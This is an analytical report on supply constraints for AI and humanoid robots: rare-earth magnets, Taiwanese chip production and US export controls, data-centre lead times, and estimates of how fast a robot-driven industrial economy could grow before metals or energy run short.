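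The IEA also says that the $6.5 trillion equals almost 10% of the combined GDP of the countries outside China, but this comparison overstates the damage. GDP counts only the value added at each stage of production, while a car's price includes steel, tyres and electronics from other companies, some of which could sell to other buyers. However, the estimate leaves out services that depend on these products, such as cloud computing and freight. The IEA thinks a prolonged halt could cost several times more with these services included. That is plausible if China refused all exports for years, though it would also lose most of its magnet exports.

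A stockpile could cover a shorter supply disruption. Storing the equivalent of a year of the exposed imports would have a net operating cost of around $200 million, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. That is low compared with even a small fraction of the possible losses.

### New refineries and magnet plants

In 2025, MP Materials opened a magnet plant in the United States, and the Canadian company Neo Performance Materials opened one in Estonia. Companies have announced about 14 more on new sites outside China. By 2035, existing and planned projects outside China could mine over 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year and refine somewhat less than 40,000. They could make about 57,000 tonnes of magnets and magnet alloys a year, containing only 18,000 tonnes of rare earths.

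China exported 57,000 tonnes of magnets in 2025. If every project succeeded, the rest of the world could replace roughly what it bought from China that year. But the IEA expects demand outside China to grow by half, and the projects would meet about 30% of that larger total. At an average of 3.25 kilograms per robot, 57,000 tonnes would be enough for 17.5 million humanoids, but carmakers and other buyers will want most of it.

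Building enough mines, refineries and magnet plants to meet all demand outside China would take about $60 billion over ten years, far less than the $800 billion needed for copper, nickel, lithium and cobalt. Investors hesitate mainly because the market is small and volatile. A few new plants could create a glut, and some processing steps cost 2.5 to 10 times as much outside China, so new producers would struggle if Chinese suppliers cut their prices.

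The IEA estimates that China's share of refining, 85% in 2025, would still be 70–73% in 2035 even if companies completed every announced project, according to Gulf News. The G7 countries agreed in June 2026 that no single country outside the group should control more than 60% of supply by 2030, a target they would miss with the announced projects alone.

The heavy elements will probably take longest to replace. Brazil's Serra Verde mine, which has produced all four magnet elements since 2024, is the only significant source of dysprosium and terbium outside Asia, according to Alden. The mine's target is 6,400 tonnes of mixed rare-earth oxides a year by the end of 2027, but it still needs someone to separate the oxides from one another. New rare-earth mines take about eight years to develop, half as long as copper mines take, so projects that begin now could help by the mid-2030s.

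### Recycling magnets

Recycling could reduce the need for newly mined magnet rare earths by up to 35% in 2050. Most of the recycled material would be factory scrap, which is produced where magnets are made, so nearly all of it is in China today. Old electronics already contain about 50,000 tonnes of rare earths, but their magnets are small, scattered and hard to remove.

Discarded electric-car motors are an easier source of recycled rare earths. Those outside China could contain 4,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths in 2040 and over 12,000 in 2050. The 2040 amount would be enough for about four million humanoids a year if recyclers recovered all of it and robot makers got the whole supply. Robots will contribute little at first because hardly any are old enough to scrap.

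### Motors with fewer rare earths

After the 2010 shortage, the Japanese government and manufacturers redesigned motors for cars, factory equipment and disk drives. Japan's rare-earth demand is still nearly 30% below its 2010 level. Industrial-robot makers are now reducing the magnet material in each robot too. SMM expects their output to grow by 15% in 2026 but their magnet use by only 9%, or about 5% less per robot.

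Gearing is the most effective way to reduce the magnet material in a humanoid while still using neodymium magnets. A gearbox with a ratio of $n$ multiplies the motor's torque by about $n$, so a smaller motor with smaller magnets can do the same work. Alden associates the low end of the 2 to 4.5 kilogram range with the high gear ratios common in Western robots, and the high end with Chinese designs that use larger motors and little gearing. However, the joint turns $n$ times more slowly than the motor, and the motor's resistance to sudden movement, as felt at the joint, grows with $n^2$, so a highly geared leg yields less easily when it hits the ground.

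Ferrite magnets, which consist mainly of iron oxide, can replace neodymium magnets entirely. A ferrite motor must be about 30% heavier to produce the same torque, so a robot with 15 kilograms of motors would gain 4.5 kilograms. Ferrite motors also take up more room, which matters most in the hands. But the hands contain only a modest share of the magnets, and most other joints could probably use ferrite.

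Motors without magnets create their field with current alone. In a robot that has to stand still or hold a load, this extra current would heat the joints and drain the battery. Electric cars can use such motors more easily because their wheels keep turning while the motors work, and every car that uses them leaves magnets for robots. However, Adamas Intelligence warns that these motors need more copper.

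Robot makers could combine these methods. Suppose a highly geared robot needs 2 kilograms of neodymium magnets and ferrite replaces three quarters of them, leaving half a kilogram. If robots got a tenth of the 57,000 tonnes planned outside China for 2035, that would be enough for about 11 million robots a year, instead of 1.8 million at today's average per robot. These robots would be heavier and less agile, and their makers would have to redesign and test the joints before a cutoff.

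## Chip factories in Taiwan and export controls on chips

China can hold back Western robot makers by refusing to sell them magnets, and the United States has barred sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. But nearly all of these chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. Either country could therefore cut off the other's supply of chips, and a war over Taiwan would cut off the supply to both.

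### From design to finished chip

The American company Nvidia designs most AI accelerators (the chips that train and run AI models) but has no chip factories. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software and send the design to TSMC, which builds the chip layer by layer on a silicon wafer. A lithography machine projects the pattern for each layer onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that use it. Advanced packaging then joins the finished processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

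Akimitsu gives the leading share at each step. He gives no HHI for two of the steps, so for those the table lists the square of the leading share, which is the minimum the HHI could be.

| Step | Leader | Share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms together | 74% | 2,030 |
| Design of AI accelerators | Nvidia | 86% | at least 7,400 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |
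| Making the most advanced processors | Taiwan | 92% | at least 8,460 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms | 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |

The 92% figure for Taiwan's share of advanced chip capacity comes from a 2021 source and may now be too high. *US to hold over 20% of advanced chip capacity by 2030* (Evertiq, 2025) reports that the research firm TrendForce put the share at 71% in 2021. TrendForce's figure is probably lower because it counted somewhat older processes as advanced. The 92% figure is closer to the truth for AI chips, which *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) says are made almost exclusively in Taiwan. Buying from Nvidia's competitors doesn't avoid this dependence, since Google's AI chips also come from TSMC.

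Gallium production is more concentrated than most of these steps, but a country can stockpile gallium or install recovery equipment at an existing refinery. Few buyers would stockpile AI chips, because newer ones soon outperform them. A new chip factory also takes longer to build than a gallium plant. Epoch AI estimates that a cutting-edge factory takes four to five years, including about three of construction. Permits and other preparations can take most of the rest, and a new factory then needs time to raise the share of its chips that work. Adding machines to an existing factory takes about two years, partly because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines.

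### What the United States refused to sell

US export rules of October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips in China, so it designed slower versions, such as the H20, for Chinese customers. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese companies buy the much faster H200. The conditions included a 25% tariff and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

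The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. But the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 still ran mainly on chips of the H200's generation.

China then kept many of the H200s out itself because it wanted its technology companies to use domestic processors. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company stopped shipping them in November and has not said why.

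### What reached China anyway

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. An October 2023 rule barred exports of chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention rented computing time. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought the chips and sold computing time on them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%.

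In November 2026 the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Large AI clusters contain 100,000 chips or more, so the rule would prevent Chinese companies from renting enough to train a leading model, if the United States can enforce it. Some Chinese companies are already looking for ways to use data centres in America and Europe through local firms with no obvious link to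 China.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time. The H200s held in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power, so Beijing's own import policy may have deprived Chinese companies of about as much as smugglers had supplied over several years.

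Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nobody knows China's total computing power precisely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claims only that its estimate is right to within a factor of ten, mainly because rentals and smuggling are hard to observe.

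### Huawei's chips and Chinese models

Huawei, a telecommunications company, makes China's most powerful AI chips and planned to produce about 750,000 of its latest model in 2026. It connects many of them into clusters to make up for their lower speed. Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production, and if it used only Chinese memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Memory should be easier to get by 2030, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's, partly because Huawei lacks access to the most advanced manufacturing.

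Chinese models trail by much less. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. According to Akimitsu, Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for about 66% of use in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. That figure covers only one platform, and its users may choose a model because it is cheap.

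The lag may have grown during 2026. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that engineers at the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said a shortage of computing capacity had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers shortly after it released a model in July, and in November DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read to free more chips for training.

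### Lost computing power or a spur to innovation

Supporters of the controls argue that they greatly limit China's computing power. The Institute for Progress estimated that if no American AI chips reached China in 2026, legally or otherwise, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a scaled-down version of its next generation of chips, the ratio would fall below four to one. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

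Critics answer that Chinese companies learned to do more with less because chips were scarce. Van de Graaf points to DeepSeek, whose January 2025 model cost a fraction as much to train as comparable American ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China should stay dependent on American technology, since otherwise it will develop chips that Washington can't control.

The evidence for lost computing power is stronger. At the recent growth rate of chip sales, about 2.5 times a year, closing a 31-fold gap would take nearly four years. Chinese models probably lag by only months because their developers rented or smuggled many of the chips that export controls were meant to keep from them, and because they could learn from published American research. Greater efficiency also helped, but American companies can copy an efficient method and run it on more chips.

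The critics have a better case on domestic supply. China's government has left 600,000 useful chips in a Hong Kong warehouse, so it evidently cares more about building its own industry than about a year's computing. Still, it might have made that choice without the controls, and China's chipmakers remain far behind. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, and the results will be a better test of what Chinese chipmakers can do.

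The export controls have probably had little effect on AI's growth worldwide. As long as TSMC can sell every advanced chip it makes, the chips that China cannot buy go to other customers. A conflict over Taiwan would reduce the supply of chips for everyone.

### A blockade or a war

In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its GDP. The scenario assumes that China invades, the United States joins the fighting and Taiwan's chip exports stop, along with disrupted shipping, trade sanctions and falling financial markets. Bloomberg estimated that a blockade without a war would cost the world about 5% of GDP in the first year. Both figures are losses of GDP, unlike the $6.5 trillion of production that depends on Chinese magnets. The estimates rely on guesses about how far the fighting and sanctions would spread, and they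 predate most of the AI boom. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026, and many of those buildings would be of little use without Taiwanese chips.

A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip factories without damaging them, because they rely on imported fuel, chemicals and gases such as helium. They could restart within months of the blockade ending. A war might destroy the factories or scatter their engineers, and the world would then need new factories.

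Suppose Taiwan's output stopped tomorrow. Every AI chip has to pass through each step of production, so the share of output that survives, $a$, depends on the worst-affected step:

$$a=\min(a_{\text{processors}},\,a_{\text{memory}},\,a_{\text{packaging}})$$

If Taiwan's chip production stopped, memory would be least affected, since most of it comes from South Korea. About 8% of the most advanced processor capacity lies outside Taiwan. AI companies could outbid phone makers for that capacity, as they could for copper, and get more than 8% of their usual processors. They could not gain much by outbidding others for packaging, because AI chips already use most of it. TSMC does 90% of this packaging, mainly in Taiwan. Perhaps a tenth of AI chip production would therefore continue at first, or less if the remaining factories could not make the same designs.

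Existing chips would keep working, however. The world's stock of AI computing power would stop growing quickly, but it wouldn't collapse. Let $g$ be the rate at which chip sales have been growing. If they have grown at that rate for some time, a year's sales are about $g$ times the stock. After an interruption of $T$ years in which a share $a$ of output continues, the stock is

$$\frac{S_T}{S_0}=1+agT$$

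times its starting size, ignoring chips that wear out. Growth of 2.5 times a year makes $g$ about 0.92. The table compares the 8% of processor capacity outside Taiwan today with the 45% that may lie elsewhere in 2030.

| Length of interruption | 8% of output continues | 45% continues | No interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.07 times | 1.41 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 years | 1.15 times | 1.82 times | 6.3 times |
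| 4 years | 1.29 times | 2.65 times | 39 times |

The last column overstates the loss after four years, since AI companies would struggle to find electricity for 39 times as many chips. But even if growth without a war were much slower, losing Taiwan's factories would delay the growth of AI computing power by years. Companies could still improve their models by using existing chips more efficiently, or by shifting some computing time from customers to research.

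### How soon other factories could help

The 45% comes from TrendForce, which expects Taiwan's share of advanced output to fall to about 55% by 2030, according to SemiMedia. TrendForce forecasts 22% for the United States, including the factories TSMC is building in Arizona. According to SemiMedia's *TSMC expands US investment, Taiwan to retain over 80% capacity by 2030* (2025), American plants will provide 6% of TSMC's output by 2035. The two figures are compatible because the 6% is a share of everything TSMC makes, while the 22% is a share of the world's advanced capacity and includes other companies.

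More money has done little to get these factories running sooner. Michigan Public (2025) reports that when TSMC planned to invest $65 billion in Arizona, the state was already forecast to make about a fifth of the most advanced chips by 2030. TSMC then raised its plan to $165 billion, but the three extra factories will not begin mass production until after 2030. In July 2026 it announced another $100 billion and four more plants, for a total of 12. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives no completion dates.

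Until about 2030, factories elsewhere could replace only a small part of Taiwan's AI chip output. In the early 2030s they might replace perhaps half, if they have enough packaging capacity and customers have adapted their designs. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but customers have to rework and test a design made for TSMC's process before either company can manufacture it, which can take a year or more.

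Replacing all of Taiwan's chip factories would take longer than the four to five years needed for a single factory. Builders in several countries would order machines from ASML at the same time, and ASML could not quickly multiply its output. The builders would also need experienced staff. The Stimson Center expects most advanced chips to come from Taiwan for the foreseeable future because the island's suppliers and skilled workers are hard to reproduce elsewhere.

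Some people hope that this dependence will prevent a war. According to the "silicon shield" theory, China will not attack factories it needs, and the United States will defend them. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that closer business ties could strengthen the shield. Under a trade deal of January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries. The shield probably makes an attack less attractive, but it protects Taiwan less if Chinese leaders care more about the island than about its factories. American export controls also give China less reason to spare the factories, because the controls already deny it the best AI chips.

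### Do longer lead times slow AI without a war?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that computing power would grow more slowly even in peacetime. Small AI projects can rent chips almost immediately. Larger ones need their own data centres, and still larger ones need new power plants and chip factories.

| Main task | A company's investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
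| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds roughly a year to the lead time. Investors don't know whether a much larger AI system will be profitable, so they prefer to finance one step, see how much the new system earns, and then decide on the next. Longer lead times therefore make them wait longer before financing another step.

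Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion of computing equipment at the time. At growth of 2.2 times a year, OpenAI would have $1 trillion of equipment in about 2030, or around 2035 with longer lead times. That increase is a little less than two factors of ten, so a single extra wait would add under two years. The delay reaches five years because each late investment also delays the ones after it.

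The argument is weakest where builders can do several things at once. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects usually take one to two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI admits that the extra wait per tenfold increase could be only four months, and that companies could keep increasing the computing power used for training for another year or two by taking chips from other work.

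Construction of AI computing capacity has not slowed so far in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5 times a year, which is slower than during the surge of 2023. Shipments of Google's chips through its partner Broadcom doubled from the second quarter to the third, to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The largest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on data centres this year, so investors have been less cautious than Epoch AI expected.

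But it is too early to reject the argument. Chips sold in 2026 come from factories that companies began planning years ago, and many go into data centres whose owners secured power before the queues for grid connections grew. Akimitsu reports that a typical new American power plant now waits about five years for a connection, up from less than two in 2008. Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years, longer than Epoch AI's own estimate for projects of that size. Data centres can avoid some of the wait by generating their own electricity, but chipmakers have no similar way to get a new factory sooner. If Epoch AI is right, the slowdown should therefore appear when AI companies want more chips than the factories already under construction can make.

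## Factories run by robots that build more robots

A new chip factory takes four to five years to build because people do the work, using machines that other people made. If robots could do all of that work, including making more robots, industry might grow much faster than it ever has. Its demand for metals and energy would grow too.

### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, for Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They start by assuming that AI can do most intellectual work, and expect physical production to then grow in three stages.

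In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches them through cameras and microphones, advises them as they work, and reorganises whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would become about twice as productive, better-run firms would produce three times as much, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the workforce. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* adds that this could happen within a few years.

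The tenfold estimate is probably too high. The best firms produce about three times as much as the average partly because they have better workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the advantage twice. Extra workers also need equipment, so a copper mine that doubles its staff but keeps the same crushers won't produce twice as much copper.

In the second stage, robots and other machines take over all physical work. A network of mines, refineries and factories makes the parts for more of its own machines, and the network as a whole doubles in about a year, although no single robot copies itself. In the third stage, nanotechnology (machines that build things at the scale of atoms) doubles in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base that speed on animals with brains, such as fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks.

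Growth would also speed up within the second stage, because products get cheaper as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings. If the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on, the robots could reach any number in under six years. Growth would have to stop before then, and they think the limit would be energy, not raw materials. If robots ran on 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth and used 100 watts each, like a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them. They grant that materials might hold up growth earlier, but guess that better mining, greater efficiency and substitute materials would prevent this, as they have in the past.

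### Where the one-year doubling comes from

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. The first treats industry as a machine that makes more of itself. If equipment worth $K$ produces new equipment worth $V$ each year, the doubling time is roughly

$$T=\frac{K}{V}$$

American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so $T$ is about two years. The calculation leaves out the cost of labour, but Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would make up for that. They also expect AI management to cut $T$ by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

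The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and twice as productively as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price is for robots built in existing factories, and doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labour in the robot factories lowers it to about one.

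Both estimates are rough, and their appendix ends by suggesting "a few years". The first counts only manufacturing, but manufacturers buy metal and electricity from mines and power stations, which also have to double, and power stations need far more capital than factories for each dollar of output. The second values robots' work at today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful.

### Growth rates from input-output tables

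Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, fills that gap. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He assumes that robots and AI replace every worker but that production methods stay the same. If industry puts all its output back into growth, then

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

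Here $x$ lists the yearly output of every industry. $Ax$ is what they use up in production, such as steel and electricity, and $Dx$ is the equipment that replaces what wears out. The last term is new equipment, where $B$ gives the capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output and $g$ is the growth rate. The largest $g$ that satisfies the equation is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

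Suppose, for example, that an economy has one industry, in which each dollar of annual output uses up 50 cents of inputs and 4 cents of replacement equipment, and requires 80 cents of capital. Reinvesting the remaining 46 cents could expand the capital by 46/80, or 58% a year.

Binder adds one obstacle at a time. The growth rates below are compounded continuously.

| Included in the calculation | Growth per year, current hours | Doubling time | Growth per year, round the clock | Doubling time |
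|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Twice the capital for mining and fuel | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and installation | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

These speeds apply to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metal and buildings, unlike today's American economy. In the second part, Binder models the change from today's economy to that one. Energy production is the slowest essential industry to expand, and with realistic delays and savings its first doubling takes four to five years and the next about half as long. In the third part, Binder lets industry choose among existing and older production methods now that labour is cheap, and gets doubling times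 of four to eight months. He did not recalculate the effect of resource depletion at that speed.

The tables include mines, smelters and refineries, which barely slow growth. If mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took 20 times as much capital, the round-the-clock rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. Fuel matters more, since needing five times the capital for oil and gas would cut the rate to 0.58. Replacing fossil fuels would cut it to 0.50 with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is too high because four hours of storage would not get a grid through the night.

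But the tables measure everything in dollars, so an essential input as cheap as gallium barely affects them. Removing it would scarcely change $g$, even though factories could no longer make the power supplies that depend on it. Binder also models a closed economy that can make everything it needs at today's cost, whereas the United States produces no primary gallium and buys its most advanced lithography machines from one Dutch company. His growth rates therefore describe what industry could do if no government or supplier restricted its inputs.

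Binder's appendix on minerals is less reassuring than his main result. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so an economy ten times as large would need about 7 billion tonnes more. That exceeds the 5 billion tonnes in all known and expected deposits. He estimates that miners would by then be working ore with only 0.15% copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. He expects aluminium to replace copper in most electrical uses before that point. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years, so the switch would have to be quick.

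Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right. Binder shows that today's equipment could reproduce itself in about a year, a possibility that most economists leave out of their growth forecasts. This does not establish whether owners, governments and suppliers would allow it.

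### One million robots, doubling every year

A simple example shows which materials would run short first. It assumes the following:

- The world starts with one million humanoid robots, and the number doubles every year.
- Each robot weighs 60 kilograms, Adamas Intelligence's figure for the average humanoid today.
- Each contains 3 kilograms of neodymium magnets and 6 kilograms of copper.
- Supplies stay at today's level, and nobody else buys any.

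In year $n$, factories build $2^{n-1}$ million robots. If each contains $m$ kilograms of a material, they need

$$M_n = m \times 2^{n-1}$$

thousand tonnes of it that year.

| Year | Robots built | Material needed | Supply it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 million | 96,000 tonnes of magnets | Output planned outside China for 2035 (57,000 tonnes) |
| 8 | 128 million | 384,000 tonnes of magnets | World magnet output (about 240,000 tonnes) |
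| 13 | 4.1 billion | 25 million tonnes of copper | World mine output (23 million tonnes) |
| 16 | 33 billion | 2.0 billion tonnes in total | World steel output (about 1.9 billion tonnes) |

The uncertainty about magnet output hardly matters. If it were 300,000 tonnes, robots would still pass it in year 8.

Magnets run short first, although they make up only a twentieth of the robot's weight, because the world makes thousands of times more steel than magnets. A designer can replace a small, specialised part without changing most of the machine. Using ferrite in most joints and only half a kilogram of neodymium magnets per robot delays the shortage from year 8 to year 10. With no neodymium at all, copper becomes the first limit, in year 13. If aluminium then replaces the copper, the next limit is the total mass of the robots. Substitution cannot remove that limit, because any replacement for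 steel must also be produced. The remaining options are to make the robots lighter or to produce more metal.

Each substitution therefore delays the shortage by a few years, and the delay does not lengthen as the industry grows. Halving the amount of a material in each robot always delays the shortage by the time the industry takes to double. After its 2010 rare-earth shortage, Japan took about 15 years to cut its demand by nearly 30%. A 30% cut would let an industry that doubles every year keep up that pace for about six more months.

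The example leaves out the factories, mines and power stations that the robots would need. In Binder's fast-growing economy, making robots accounts for only 1.4% of output, compared with about 20% for construction and 17% for machinery. If all of this doubled every year, steel output would have to start doubling in the first year, not the sixteenth. But robots that build mines and steelworks would also increase the supplies that the example holds fixed.

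The same arithmetic makes Davidson and Hadshar's 100 trillion robots look doubtful, at least if they are built like today's. They would weigh 6 trillion tonnes, as much as all the steel produced in about 3,000 years at the present rate. Their magnets would contain roughly 80 billion tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium, nearly 900 times the world's reserves of all rare earths combined. Energy could still be the final limit, but only if the robots were made from elements as common as iron, aluminium and silicon.

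### Can mines double every year?

Critics of the industrial explosion object that robots cannot make raw materials. Robot factories need metal that has to be mined, and as more factories compete for it, its price rises and each new robot costs more. S&P Global expects that limited mining capacity could significantly delay humanoid robots in the 2030s, well before anyone builds them by the billion.

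Higher prices alone would slow growth without stopping it. Suppose raw materials make up 10% of a robot's cost and become ten times as expensive. The robot then costs 1.9 times as much, and the doubling time rises from one year to nearly two. Growing industries have also moved away from their scarcest input. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes how Britain's population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750 while land rents stayed almost flat. If the economy had kept its old structure, land would have become much scarcer and rents would have risen sharply. Coal and steam power prevented this by replacing wood, animals and other products of the land. This is good evidence that an economy can escape a limit that once seemed fundamental, but the change took many decades.

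Defenders of the industrial explosion reply that robots would do the mining too, miners could use poorer ores, factories would waste less, and researchers would invent new materials. These changes take very different amounts of time.

Cutting waste could start almost at once. Gallium offers the largest saving. Refineries could recover more than four times today's output from the bauxite they already process, though installing the equipment would take a few years. But two doublings of demand would use up a fourfold increase, and each saving can be made only once.

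Robots could also run existing mines day and night, though many large mines already run nearly around the clock. A mine can quickly start using poorer ore, but if the ore's copper content halved, the mine would need twice the crushing and milling capacity to produce the same amount of copper. It would also need more electricity, which Binder finds is among the slowest things to expand.

Known substitutes, such as ferrite magnets and aluminium wiring, need new designs and production lines, but these might be ready in time if robot makers prepare them before a shortage. Materials that nobody has invented yet are less likely to be ready. AI might find promising candidates quickly, but engineers would still have to test whether a new magnet keeps its strength after years in a hot motor, and then build factories to make it.

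New mines take longest. A three-year construction period would not by itself prevent yearly doubling, because builders could start enough mines to multiply capacity by eight every three years. The difficulty is how many they would need to have under way. If output doubles every year and a mine takes $L$ years to develop, the mines in development at any moment must together have

$$2^L-1$$

times the capacity of all the mines now working. For three years this is 7 times, which a robot economy could perhaps manage, since mines cost much less than the rest of industry. For five years it is 31 times. For the 17 years that a copper deposit now takes from discovery to first output, it is about 131,000 times.

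Growth would slow long before anyone tried that. Binder gives a formula for an economy in which all new capital arrives after a delay $\tau$. If capital would grow at rate $r$ with no delay, the actual rate $g$ satisfies

$$g = r\,e^{-g\tau}$$

With $r$ at 0.8, close to his round-the-clock result, the doubling time is 1.2 years for a six-month delay, 2.9 years for a five-year delay, and 6.1 years for a 17-year delay. These are worst cases, since most equipment arrives much sooner than a mine, but they are roughly right if industry can't grow without new mines and has no spare metal.

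Much therefore depends on how much time AI could cut from those 17 years. Robots working around the clock might greatly shorten construction, but the steps before it take most of the time. Robots could drill more exploration holes at once, and AI could finish the studies in days. Permits are harder to speed up. Binder's third part makes the political assumption that regulatory delays disappear entirely. A government or the people living above a deposit could still refuse permission, and would have more reason to if companies wanted to dig thousands of new mines.

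Yearly doubling therefore looks possible for a few years, while industry uses up idle capacity, waste, and metal from deposits that companies have already explored. Continuing for a decade would require building new mines in a year or two, or making machines almost entirely from common elements.

### Energy and waste heat

Every doubling also needs energy, and no other material can replace it. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a paper for that year's System Dynamics Conference in Delft, calculated how long energy use could keep growing. If use grows at a constant rate $r$, it reaches a given limit after

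$$t=\frac{k}{r}$$

years. For a limit on yearly use, $k$ is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by today's use. For a fuel, it comes from the depletion formula used earlier for copper. Nachtrieb and Smith start from the world's total energy use of 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules) and compare several growth rates.

| Limit | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
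|---|---|---|
| Use equals all the sunlight reaching Earth | 303 | 61 |
| Waste heat raises Earth's surface to 100°C | 333 | 67 |
| The oceans run out of deuterium, a fuel for nuclear fusion | 680 | 147 |
| Use equals the Sun's entire output | 1,020 | 204 |

The heat limit exists because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth must radiate into space. More efficient computers can't avoid this limit if total energy use keeps rising. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that the 67-year estimate is too long, since Earth would become uninhabitable well before its surface reached boiling point. By Nachtrieb and Smith's method, waste heat equal to about 15% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm the surface by roughly 10°C, and at 15% growth that would happen in about 45 years. The post also objects that they leave out the energy for building data centres,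 but their starting figure covers all of the world's energy use, including construction.

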